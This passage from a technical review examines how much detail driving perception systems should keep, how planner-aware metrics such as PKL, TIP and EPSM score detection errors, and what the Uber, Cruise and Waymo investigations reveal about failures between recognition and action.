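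Another option is to leave rewards out of the distance, as Toso, Shadunts and colleagues (2026) do in *JEPA-Bisim*. The formula then has a trivial solution in which every distance is zero, so they add a term that keeps the representations spread out. In a maze and an object-pushing task, their system performed better when backgrounds changed than the system it was based on. It can also plan for new goals without retraining. But the detail it keeps depends on how things move, so it may not distinguish a hot pan from a cold one that moves in the same way.

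### Agents with many goals

An agent with one fixed goal can discard a lot of detail. Two theorems from Google DeepMind concern agents that must also do well when their surroundings or goals change.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that if an agent keeps its regret low across a large set of changes to its environment, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model, which describes how each variable affects the others. The proof relies on finding the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose a car brakes when the probability that an object is a child is above 1/1001, and experimenters want to know how often objects on a certain road are children. They tell the car that they will replace a share *q* of the objects with children, and raise *q* until the car switches from driving on to braking. If it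 switches at *q* = 0.0005, then about 0.05% of the original objects must be children, because the original and added children together have to make up 1/1001 of the objects.

The theorem assumes that the agent adapts to changes in every environment variable and that its decision does not alter those variables. If the agent's regret is above zero, the reconstructed model may lack weak causal links. The theorem covers only the causes of the agent's reward, and Richens and Everitt exclude changes of goal. A car penalised only for human injury could therefore satisfy the theorem without distinguishing dogs from bags, unless dogs contribute to human injuries, for example by making drivers swerve.

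Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, turned to changes of goal. Their agent must achieve many goals, each made up of as many as *n* steps in sequence. For each goal, its probability of success is at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible. If *P* is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, its choices reveal an estimate *P̂* with

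|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)))

With *n* = 51 and *δ* = 0.1, the error for an event with a probability of 0.5 is at most about 0.11. For an event with a probability of 0.005, the limit is about 0.015, three times the probability. The agent could therefore meet the theorem's conditions while acting as if a one-in-200 hazard never occurred. Reducing that limit to 0.001 would require goals of about 11,000 steps. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that agents may not need to learn about rare events, and they prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action needs no world model.

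The theorem's assumptions also leave out much of what matters for safety. It assumes that the agent sees the full state of the environment and so can already tell states apart. It also requires every state to be reachable from every other, which is untrue of any world where people can die. The result shows that the agent's choices contain a model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) extends the argument to agents that see only part of their environment, act partly at random and do well only on average. These agents too must keep the distinctions that their tasks test, but they need not keep any others. An agent can also do well on average while failing every test of a rare kind. If one test in 1,000 involves a dog, failing all the dog tests raises the agent's average regret, on a scale from 0 to 1, by at most 0.001.

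### Did evolution favour truth?

Vision scientists have a similar dispute about animals. *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, by Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, compares two strategies. One estimates the true state of the world and acts on the estimate, while the other maximises the expected payoff for survival and reproduction. The paper proves that the payoff strategy does consistently better, and that its advantage grows with the number of different perceptions an animal can have. Donald Hoffman, a co-author, concludes that perception is more like the icons on a computer screen than a picture of reality.

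In the example of the bag and the child, an observer who settles on the most likely state sees a bag and drives on, while one using the payoff strategy goes by expected loss and brakes. An observer who estimated the probability of each true state, without settling on one, would also brake. The example is therefore a strong argument against acting on a single best guess, but a weaker one against representing the world accurately.

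In *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth*, Martínez (2019) replies that the argument holds only when an animal's informational links to the world are very simple. If the animal has to combine several kinds of information to work out what is useful, it does best by first representing the facts. Suppose a moderate amount of water is normally best for an animal, and too little and too much are equally bad. An animal that perceived only payoff could see a puddle and a lake as the same, but after a drought it might need the lake and have to tell them apart. In *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception*, Angelucci and colleagues added changes in the environment to Hoffman's model and found that animals with at least partly accurate perception then did better.

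Experiments on people give some support to the idea that perception is shaped by the demands placed on it. *Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) reports three experiments that made mental shortcuts progressively less effective. Simple representations best explained people's choices when the shortcuts worked, and more complex ones did when the shortcuts failed. The experiments tested individual people on a task, so they do not settle what evolution favoured.

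### How much detail to keep

If a machine has one permanent goal and the correct penalties for bad outcomes, its perception system only needs to learn the consequences of actions, and discarding other detail makes learning easier. Cars and medical systems rarely meet those conditions, because designers correct the penalties and add new uses. Their perception systems should keep more detail than the current penalties require and leave the penalties to the planner. They don't need human categories to do this. A representation that recorded how a dog moves, how heavy it is and that it can feel pain would serve a planner as well as the word "dog", though engineers would find the word easier to check.

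Designers can estimate which extra distinctions are worth keeping by calculating their value under several possible cost matrices. Telling dogs from bags is worth nothing under the original matrix and 0.495 per encounter under the corrected one. If there is a 10% chance that the matrix will be corrected in this way, the distinction is worth about 0.05 per encounter now. Variety in training will not preserve a rare distinction, so designers would have to include enough dogs in the training data and check that the representation separates them from bags. They can do this only for corrections that someone has foreseen. For other corrections, they can store the original sensor data so they have something to retrain on.

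## Measuring perception errors by their effect on the plan

A perception system that keeps the right distinctions will still make mistakes, and engineers need to know which ones are dangerous. The usual scores for object detectors are little help in identifying them. A predicted box counts as correct if it is close enough to a real object of the same class. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Lowering the confidence threshold for reporting a box usually raises recall and reduces precision. Average precision summarises this trade-off as the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mean average precision is its average over all classes.

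Suppose we test two detectors on 100 cars and 100 pedestrians, and neither produces false positives. One misses only a parked car in the distance, and the other misses only a pedestrian in the lane. Each has an average precision of 0.99 for one class and 1 for the other, so both have a mean of 0.995. The nuScenes detection score combines this mean with errors in position, size, heading and speed, but neither measure accounts for whether a missed object is in the vehicle's path.

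### Comparing two plans

In *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020) proposed scoring a detector by how much its errors change a car's plan. They first trained a neural network planner on about 1.2 million recorded car paths from nuScenes. The planner takes a map and the boxes around all nearby objects over the previous two seconds. For each quarter-second over roughly the next four seconds, it outputs the probability that the car will be in each 30-centimetre square of road.

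To score a detector, they run this planner once on the true boxes, which people have labelled, and once on the detector's boxes. If *P*t and *Q*t are the two sets of probabilities for time *t*, the score is

PKL = Σ *D*(*P*t, *Q*t), summed over the future times *t*

where *D*(*P*, *Q*) = Σ *P*(*x*) log(*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)), summed over all squares *x*. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. A perfect detector has a PKL of 0, and higher values are worse.

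Suppose there are only two squares, one for continuing to drive and one for stopping. Given the true objects, the planner assigns them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If the detector misses a distant parked car, the probabilities might change to 0.89 and 0.11, a divergence of about 0.0005. If it reports a phantom car just ahead, they might change to 0.1 and 0.9, a divergence of 1.76.

When Philion and colleagues removed five vehicles from each scene, PKL was worse if the missing vehicles were close or fast, while the nuScenes score hardly changed. They also used PKL to find the worst errors of MEGVII, a leading detector at the time. In the worst case, a phantom object appeared directly in front of the car and made the lorry ahead seem to be reversing. In the best case, the detector reported several people who weren't there, but the car was waiting at a traffic light and the plan stayed the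 same.

They then showed people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, pairs of two-second animations of the same scene with different artificial detection errors. People chose which set of errors was more dangerous. They used 75 scenes in which PKL and the nuScenes score disagreed, and 79% of the 730 responses agreed with PKL. This is good evidence that PKL is closer than the nuScenes score to people's idea of danger, but some participants seem to have misunderstood the task. One commented that the car "runs into an object", although the animations showed only detection errors.

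In *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics*, Guo, Caesar and colleagues (2020) calculated PKL for every entry in the nuScenes detection challenge. PKL and mean average precision ranked the entries similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.93 (1 would mean identical rankings). Among entries with a mean average precision above 0.45, the correlation was only 0.47, so the choice of score matters most when engineers are comparing good detectors.

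PKL also depends on how hard the scene is to plan for. At night, MEGVII's mean average precision fell from 0.53 to 0.37, but its median PKL improved from 0.77 to 0.30. Guo and colleagues suggest that planning was easier at night because there were fewer objects. At junctions, PKL was worse for all three detectors they examined closely, while average precision barely changed. A difference in PKL between two sets of scenes may therefore reflect the traffic rather than the detector.

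### When a small change is dangerous

PKL measures how much an error changes the plan, which doesn't always match how dangerous the change is. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (Li and Yang, 2023) illustrates this with traffic cones. In one case, a phantom cone makes the car take a wide detour, which only wastes time. In another, an error moves the car's path slightly to the right, and the car hits a real cone. PKL would rate the first error as worse because it changes the plan more.

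Guo and colleagues also found that, oddly, adding more phantom cars can lower the PKL. When they surrounded a car with phantoms three metres away, five phantoms gave a PKL of 199, but 30 gave 179. They suggest that the planner looks for a way through a few cars but plans to stay still when there are many.

Li and Yang, who work at the driverless-car company QCraft, compare the planner's costs instead of its paths. Let *a*\* be the best action given the true scene, and let *A*(*a*) be the advantage of *a*\* over another action *a*, meaning the expected cost of *a* minus the expected cost of *a*\*. Their score, TIP, is

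TIP = the lowest value, over all actions *a*, of *A*perceived(*a*) − *A*true(*a*)

In one of the paper's examples, a cone stands beside the car's path, but the perception system places it in the path. Hitting a cone has a cost of 10, and braking hard has a cost of 5. Driving on is better than braking by 5 in the true scene but worse by 5 in the perceived scene, so TIP is −10. TIP can also detect an error that leaves the path unchanged. If phantom cones appear close to both sides of the car, the car may keep going straight, but the expected cost of doing so rises.

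In QCraft's own recordings, PKL was almost zero in many scenes where TIP showed a substantial effect. In one scene, a phantom object barely changed the car's path but caused a jerk (a sudden change in acceleration) of 76 m/s³, when the usual limit is about 1 m/s³. Ten human drivers compared 258 pairs of scenes with real perception errors. They agreed with TIP in 61% of the cases where it disagreed with PKL, and in 82% of the cases where it disagreed with the nuScenes score.

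Li and Yang also tested a missed stationary obstacle in front of a car travelling at 14 m/s, which needed about 30 metres to stop. TIP was worst when the obstacle was 30 metres away, because detecting it would have given the car just enough room to stop. At 20 or 25 metres, the car would have hit the obstacle even if it had detected it. But braking at the car's limit of 4 m/s² over 20 metres would still have slowed it from 14 to 6 m/s, ignoring reaction time. So whether missing the nearer obstacle is less serious depends on how the planner's costs treat crash speed.

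TIP doesn't measure the harm an error causes either. In the bag and child example, suppose the system is certain that a child is a bag. Braking is better by 1,000 in the true scene and worse by 1 in the perceived scene, so TIP is −1,001. If the system is instead certain that a bag is a child, driving on is better by 1 in the true scene and worse by 1,000 in the perceived scene, so TIP is again −1,001. The decision loss is 1,000 for the first error and only 1 for the second. TIP is the same for both because it also counts the difference between braking and driving on in the perceived scene.

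### Weighting each road user's error

Another objection to PKL is that it depends on one neural planner. A detector may score badly because of a fault in the planner, and a better planner might cope with the same errors. Ivanovic and Pavone (2021), in *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation*, therefore use a cost function that doesn't depend on a particular planner. They estimate its weights from recorded human driving, so that the drivers' actions look close to the best available. The costs cover staying in the lane, making progress, steering and accelerating gently, and keeping away from other road users.

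They then calculate how quickly the cost changes as each road user's position changes, and use this sensitivity to weight ordinary errors:

weighted error = average over road users of (weight × ordinary error)

In a simulated example, another vehicle approaches the car head-on, and two forecasts of the vehicle's path have the same average error of 0.075. The forecast that turns towards the car's path has a sensitivity of 0.90, and the one that turns away has a sensitivity of 0.21. The vehicle's true path has a sensitivity of 0.57. Each error's weight is 1 plus any amount by which the forecast's sensitivity exceeds that of the true path, so the first error has a weight of 1.33 and the second has a weight of 1.

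Ivanovic and Pavone tested the MEGVII detector on nuScenes with a stricter accuracy requirement for locating cars that had more influence on the plan. The detector's average precision fell, so some of its errors involved cars that mattered. They also found that distance is a poor guide to importance, because the closest road users are often pedestrians on the pavement who don't affect the plan.

Li and Yang point out that these sensitivities describe only small changes, so they don't cover a large error such as missing a pedestrian altogether. The shape of the cost function can also hide a danger. Ivanovic and Pavone represent the cost of a collision as a smooth bump centred on the other road user. The bump is flat at its peak, so the collision term's sensitivity is zero if the forecast puts both road users in exactly the same place.

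### Counting the braking

A score such as −10 has no obvious physical meaning. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, instead estimate how hard a car would have to brake or steer because of each error. If the car is closing on an object at speed *v*, the object is a distance *R* ahead and the car takes a time *t* to react, then the braking required is

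*a* = *v*² / (2(*R* − *vt*))

With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, a car travelling at 10 m/s needs to brake at 2.9 m/s² for a stationary object 20 metres away, and at 7.1 m/s² for one 10 metres away. For a missed object, Kaul and colleagues report the hardest braking required at any moment while the detector misses it, taking into account the object's own acceleration. For a phantom object, they multiply the average braking by the time the phantom lasts to estimate how much speed the car would lose unnecessarily. They separately measure the sideways acceleration needed to steer around the object.

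They tested three systems on nuScenes and Argoverse 2, another public collection of recorded drives. The table shows the results for cars on nuScenes. Each phantom or missed car counts once, however long the error lasts.

| System | Phantom cars | Total unnecessary loss of speed | Missed cars | Sum of hardest braking required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB3DMOT (lidar) | 36,239 | 60,242 m/s | 3,252 | 7,550 m/s² |
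| CenterPoint (lidar) | 40,172 | 39,955 m/s | 3,554 | 8,247 m/s² |
| BEVFusion (lidar and cameras) | 3,440 | 4,723 m/s | 3,865 | 9,766 m/s² |

CenterPoint reported more phantoms than AB3DMOT, but they would have caused less unnecessary braking. One of AB3DMOT's phantoms lasted 19 seconds. Braking for it would never have exceeded 1.6 m/s², but would have slowed the car by a total of 7.2 m/s, or 26 km/h. BEVFusion had by far the fewest phantoms but missed the most cars, and the cars it missed required the most braking.

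Kaul and colleagues also compared their measures with time to collision, the distance to an object divided by the closing speed. Among 3,237 missed objects that would have required braking harder than 3 m/s², 32% had a time to collision above four seconds, which engineers usually consider safe. But many of these misses may be harmless, because the method ignores lanes when it checks whether two vehicles could collide. About 90% of the missed cars that it rated critical on nuScenes were outside the path of the car that missed them. Kaul and colleagues therefore recommend the measures for finding errors to examine, not for certifying that a system is safe.

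The estimated loss of speed can't be taken literally either, because the car in the recording never reacts to the phantom. The calculation therefore keeps adding braking after a real car would have stopped. The largest value for a single phantom was 200 m/s, or 720 km/h.

### Adding the likely injury

Two missed objects can be equally urgent to brake for, even if hitting one would dent a bumper and hitting the other would kill someone. *EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines the urgency of each missed object with the likely severity of a collision. Urgency depends mainly on the time to collision and on how close the two vehicles will pass. It is close to 1 when the time to collision is one second and close to 0 when it is four. Severity comes from statistical models of real accidents and, for a pedestrian, for example, depends on the car's speed and the pedestrian's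 age. Multiplying urgency by severity gives the danger of each miss, and the score gives extra weight to the most dangerous misses so that many correct detections cannot hide them.

The method also scores lane detection and combines this with the object score, giving more weight to the lower of the two. If the object score is 0.04 and the lane score is a perfect 1, the combined score is 0.16, while a simple average would be 0.52. Finally, the method lowers the combined score if the system misplaces the lane and misses an object inside it.

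Gamerdinger and colleagues tested EPSM on 159 simulated accidents from the DeepAccident dataset. In one, the system failed to detect a car approaching a junction from the left. As the two cars got closer, the object safety score fell from 0.74 to 0.04. The F1 score, a standard combination of precision and recall, stayed between 0.76 and 0.93 because the system detected most of the other objects. Across all the accidents, the average F1 score for objects was 0.97 and the average object safety score was 0.70.

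The researchers generated these detections with statistical sensor models instead of real detectors, which let them create the errors they wanted to study. Every scenario also contained a collision, so the test shows that EPSM can detect a dangerous miss, but not how often it gives a low score when no crash would follow.

### Deciding where to look

Engineers can calculate these scores only after a drive, because they need to know which objects were really there. While driving, a car can still estimate which objects matter. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) introduced a model that rates each object by its distance, whether its path may cross the car's, and the time to a possible collision. Ceccarelli and Montecchi use these ratings in *Better and safer autonomous driving with predicted object relevance* to choose which detections to pass to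 the planner.

Most systems discard every detection below a fixed confidence threshold. Ceccarelli and Montecchi tried removing confident detections that seemed irrelevant and keeping less confident ones that seemed relevant. With six detectors on nuScenes, filtering by both relevance and confidence improved PKL. *Object criticality for safer navigation* (Ceccarelli, 2024) also reports a lower risk of missing relevant objects. Keeping an uncertain detection because it could be dangerous follows the same reasoning as braking for an object that is probably a bag. But the relevance ratings depend on the detector's own estimates of position and speed, so a filter can remove a dangerous object if the detector puts it in the wrong place.

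A car could also use more computing power on difficult images. Pham Cong and Ho (2026), in *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, tested whether this improves decisions. They ran the same detector at low and high resolution, gave both outputs to the same planner, and compared the resulting losses. Across their tests, 34–62% of the high-resolution outputs that changed the loss increased it. In one image, the detector found a bus at high resolution that it had missed at low resolution, but the system placed the bus in the car's path when it was really to one side, so the car braked hard unnecessarily.

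On all 850 labelled nuScenes scenes, using high resolution for every image reduced the braking loss by an estimated 1.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from an 18.3% increase to a 17.4% reduction. Using it for at most one in five images, and choosing the best ones in hindsight, would have reduced the loss by 31%, but a real car has to choose before it knows the result. The learned methods that Pham Cong and Ho tested achieved part of this reduction, but most lost their advantage once the researchers counted the methods' own running time.

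*Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the planner to choose which parts of the image to examine at high resolution. The system first runs a detector at low resolution, and the planner chooses an action. The system then adds an imaginary object at one place after another and checks whether the action would change. If an object 30 metres ahead would make the car brake, the system examines that area at high resolution, even if the first pass found nothing there. It also re-examines the detected objects that led to the current action, in case one is a false detection or in the wrong place. It repeats these steps until there is nothing new to examine.

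On three datasets, this system chose the same action as full high-resolution detection in 97.5–98.7% of images, while processing about a quarter as many pixels. The researchers also tested it in 465 drives in the simulator CARLA, where the car's braking affected what happened next.

| Per drive | Full high resolution | Planner-guided |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary hard braking | 3.97 | 3.07 |
| Failures to brake when required | 0.33 | 0.28 |
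| Drives with a preventable collision | 1.1% | 0.4% |

The reduction in unnecessary braking was statistically significant, but the collision figures correspond to about five drives versus two, which is too few to show a difference. On the recorded drives, the planner-guided system detected 2 to 4 percentage points fewer of the occasions when the car needed to brake. It found only 24–45% of the relevant pedestrians and cyclists that the low-resolution pass had missed.

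Like decision-focused training, the method is limited by what the planner takes into account. If the planner ignores cyclists approaching from behind, the method will not look more closely for them.

### Other planners, live traffic and crashes

Two planners can respond very differently to the same detections. Pham Cong and Ho tested two published planners on 1,440 moments from recorded drives. Switching from low to high resolution changed the safety loss at 45 of these moments with one planner and at 5 with the other. In a separate test on nuScenes, 79 images changed the losses of both a braking controller and a learned planner, and 40 of these helped one and harmed the other. Li and Yang therefore advise engineers to test the planner thoroughly first and to compare only scores from the same planner. Engineers would then need to re-evaluate a detector whenever the planner changed.

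Using recorded traffic also limits what the scores can measure. PKL assumes that other road users do not react to the car over the next few seconds. In real traffic, the driver behind may or may not brake in time when the car stops for a phantom. A detector may also miss a pedestrian in one image and find the same pedestrian in the next, soon enough for the car to stop.

Pham Cong and Ho checked whether the effect of an error on one decision predicts what happens afterwards. They continued simulated drives for eight seconds with either low- or high-resolution detection. The choice of resolution changed the safety loss over those eight seconds in 70 cases, and in 57% of them the change was in the same direction as the effect on the first decision. The 95% confidence interval was 41% to 73%, so the agreement could be due to chance.

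None of these studies compared its score with real crashes. The closest evidence comes from people's judgements of danger and from simulated or recorded drives, including Liao and colleagues' tests of safety-weighted training. A stronger test would run the same car with several different detectors in simulated traffic that reacts to it, and check whether PKL, TIP or average precision best predicts the number of collisions. A similar comparison on public roads would take an enormous amount of driving because severe crashes are rare, and crash investigations cover only the errors that ended in a crash.

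## Failures between recognition and action in vehicles and robots

Crash investigators' records on Uber, Cruise and Waymo cars show much of what each car detected, how the system labelled it, what the system inferred and what the car then did.

### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any pedestrian crossing. Uber's automated driving system was in control. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency, but was looking down towards a phone until about a second before the impact.

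The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's recorded data to reconstruct the last seconds before the collision. The timeline below comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
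| 5.2 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The system predicted each object's path from its label and its past positions. Most labels came with a typical goal, so the system expected a vehicle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane. When the label changed, the system stopped using the positions it had recorded under the old one. The label "other" had no goal, and the system treated objects with that label as static and ignored them unless they were already directly in the car's path.

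Each change of label therefore made a walking woman look like a stationary object. When a label lasted long enough, the system predicted that she would move, but along the next lane, as a car or a cyclist would. It did not predict that she would cross in front of the car until 1.2 seconds before impact.

The labels were wrong, but the design also made safety depend on them when it didn't have to. Someone crossing a road is in danger whether the system calls her a pedestrian, a cyclist or an unknown object, and her successive positions would have shown that she was moving towards the car's lane. Even the right label might not have been enough, because away from a crossing the system had only a pedestrian's observed speed and direction to predict whether she would cross, and it discarded her past positions whenever her label changed. Uber later changed the software to keep them.

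### One second without braking

The system predicted the collision 1.2 seconds before impact but did not brake. Uber had programmed it to suppress braking for one second whenever avoiding a collision would take unusually hard or sudden braking. During that second, the system could check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator could take over. Uber told the NTSB it was concerned that false alarms could make the car brake violently and unnecessarily.

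At 43 mph (69 km/h), however, a car travels about 19 metres in a second. Uber relied on the operator to take over during the one-second suppression, but the system gave no alert until that second was over, 0.2 seconds before the impact.

After the pause, the car followed another rule. If braking within the system's limits could still prevent the collision, the car would brake as hard as those limits allowed. If not, it would sound an alert and slow gradually. In effect, this rule treated all collisions as equally bad, whether they happened at 40 mph or at 10. The NTSB found that the rule increased the risk of testing on public roads, and Uber later allowed the system to brake hard to make a crash less severe.

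The suppression probably mattered less than the earlier predictions. The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22 metres from the woman when the suppression began. The system limited braking to 7 m/s² and the rate at which braking could increase to 5 m/s³. Braking within both limits from that moment would have cut the impact speed only from 39 mph to about 35 mph. If the brakes had reached 7 m/s² at once, the car would have hit her at below 20 mph, a speed far less likely to kill. When the system first labelled the woman a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres away and could have stopped in about 42 metres within both limits. A correct prediction then could have prevented the crash if the brakes responded within about 0.4 seconds.

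The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road, not the labels or the braking rule, as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators among the contributing factors. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also found that Uber had not adequately managed the risk from the system's known limitations, including its inability to classify the woman and predict her path. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking without fully replacing them.

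### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then pulled over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres).

Cruise commissioned a report from a law firm and a technical analysis from the engineering firm Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two into a single timeline and adds an analysis of the car's design. Exponent found no hardware or software fault, so the system apparently worked as its designers intended.

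The car's perception was good at first. It began tracking the pedestrian 38 seconds before hitting her and correctly predicted that she would cross its lane. She then stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The car's predictions 4.8 seconds before it hit her were consistent with a collision between her and the Nissan. But the system did not account for the possibility that two other road users might hit each other, so it had no reason to slow down even though it had located both.

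The Nissan hit the pedestrian 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did, in view of the Cruise car's camera. The Cruise car's system lost track of her about a second later and from then on recognised her only intermittently. She entered the car's lane about 6.5 metres in front of it, 0.78 seconds before the second impact. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her by braking at that moment, even allowing for the delay in the brakes. The car sent its braking command about half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h).

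Cruise's system braked because it detected something in the space ahead and assumed it might be a vulnerable road user, not because it recognised a pedestrian. Treating unknown objects as possible people is safer than treating them as static and usually harmless, as Uber's system had, but Cruise's system made this assumption too late to prevent the impact.

### From "side impact" to pulling over

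The car's collision detector then classified the crash as a side impact. Cruise's cars pulled over after some collisions to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that reduces the risk of another crash. This car stood still for about a twentieth of a second, then began to pull over.

The mistake occurred partly because the car's own body blocked the lidar's view of the woman. A mapping error also helped trigger the manoeuvre. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the system detected them only briefly and did not classify or track them. The car eventually stopped because a wheel was slipping, still without recognising that someone was trapped. If it had not stopped then, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet (30 metres).

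A label such as "side impact" is convenient because each type of collision can have its own response, but it leaves out the uncertainty about who or what the car has hit. Suppose, as in the bag-and-child example, that blocking the lane until someone checks counts as 1 unit of harm and driving with a person trapped underneath counts as 1,000. The car should then stay where it is unless the probability that someone is trapped is below about 0.1%. It had recently tracked a pedestrian a few metres away and then lost her, so it had little basis for a probability that low.

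Koopman similarly argues that the car should at least have needed approval from remote staff before moving again. Those staff connected within five seconds, when the car was already pulling over, and could see and hear what had happened. In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars because the software could make them pull over after a collision when they should have stayed still.

The reports disagree about how much to expect of the car before the impact. The law firm stressed that the crash would not have happened if the Nissan had not hit the woman first. Cruise staff called it "unrealistic" to track a pedestrian through such a collision. Koopman replied that robotaxis will inevitably encounter other people's crashes and must respond reasonably. Exponent accepted that the car failed to predict that the woman would return to its lane, that this contributed to the crash, and that an attentive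 human driver would not have driven on without investigating.

Koopman also criticises the car for more than doubling its speed earlier, while the woman was crossing its lane. It had predicted that she would be clear by the time it arrived. She was, so checking the prediction against the outcome would show no error. But Koopman argues that accelerating towards someone on a crossing may have broken California law, and it left the car less time to react when she came back.

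### Waymo and school buses

In many US states, drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights to load or unload children. The bus also extends a folding stop sign. On September 22, 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta stopped beside such a bus and then drove around the front of it, close to children getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, described the manoeuvre in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) when it opened an investigation the next month.

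Recognition may have failed in the Atlanta school bus incident. Waymo said that the car's sensors had not picked up the flashing lights and that the bus was blocking a driveway the car was trying to leave, according to The Truth About Cars' *NHTSA Investigating Waymo Self-Driving Cabs After School Bus Incident*.

In other cases, the cars seem to have recognised the buses well enough to stop, but then drove on. Waymo explained why in a recall notice to the regulator, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software includes a rule to avoid holding up priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. The rule had caused no such problem until an August 2025 release changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. While a car waited for a school bus, the system could now infer that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car would drive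 on to clear the path.

Better recognition of school buses would not have fixed this, because the rule applied specifically to school buses. More accurate predictions might not have been enough either, because a car can actually be in a bus's way and still have to wait until the children are clear. The system needed an order of priority between the two rules, since staying still would only delay the bus briefly, while driving past it could kill a child. Waymo's update gave staying still for an active school bus priority over clearing the way.

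The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the behaviour and no collisions, and it said the cars had still been able to detect and avoid pedestrians. Waymo finished installing the update on November 17, 2025, and believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

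The Austin school district told NHTSA about five more violations in November. Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* quotes the district's account of another on December 1, when a Waymo car passed a bus that had been flashing its red lights for nearly a minute.

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall has fixed the problem. According to the opening document, most of the reported incidents took place after the update. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA also aims to find the causes of the later incidents. The priority rule may explain only the first incidents.

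### When a remote worker supplies the label

At least one later incident involved a remote worker. On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. The car sent a worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", although the bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out. The car then drove past the bus. This account comes from the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The NTSB has not yet determined a cause.

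The car had correctly stopped before it received the answer. The worker then gave it a label that made driving on look safe, but did not tell it to drive on. The question also combined two judgments that the worker could get wrong independently, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. The NTSB's account does not establish which part the worker got wrong, or what the worker could see on the screen.

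Driverless-car companies say their systems can catch such mistakes. In February 2026 US Senator Edward J. Markey questioned seven of them about the staff who advise their cars. According to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, all seven said their cars would ignore dangerous advice, and Waymo said its system could reject a suggestion. His office argues that the January incident casts doubt on this assurance. More generally, a car usually asks for help because its perception is uncertain, so it may not be able to tell when the advice is wrong.

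A safer design would treat the remote worker's answer as evidence that could be wrong. Suppose the car estimates a 90% probability that the bus's signals are active, and remote workers answer such questions wrongly 1% of the time. A "No" lowers that probability to about 8.3%. If passing an active school bus is 100 times as bad as waiting unnecessarily, the car should wait whenever the probability is above about 1%, so it should keep waiting after the "No".

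Asking a second worker could resolve the question. If both workers answer "No" and their mistakes are independent, the probability falls to about 0.09% and the car can go. Their mistakes may not be independent, though, since both could be looking at the same unclear video. A "Yes" needs no second opinion, because a wrong "Yes" only delays the car. This is a form of abstention in which the car takes the safe action by default while it waits for help.

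The senator's report also raises communication delay as a possible cause. Waymo reported an average one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its US staff and 250 milliseconds for those overseas. The worker in this case was in the United States, and an average delay would matter little if the bus's signals had been on for several seconds. Longer interruptions are possible, and the NTSB may find evidence of one.

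None of the seven companies would disclose how often remote staff help their cars. Without that number and a record of wrong answers, outsiders cannot estimate how reliable people are as a source of labels. A month before the January incident, NHTSA had asked Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) what role remote staff play around stopped school buses and what criteria the staff or the car use to decide that the car may proceed.

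### Household robots

Researchers can test household robots on hazards chosen in advance, without waiting for an accident. Two benchmarks do this in simulated homes, where language models or vision-language models plan the robots' actions.

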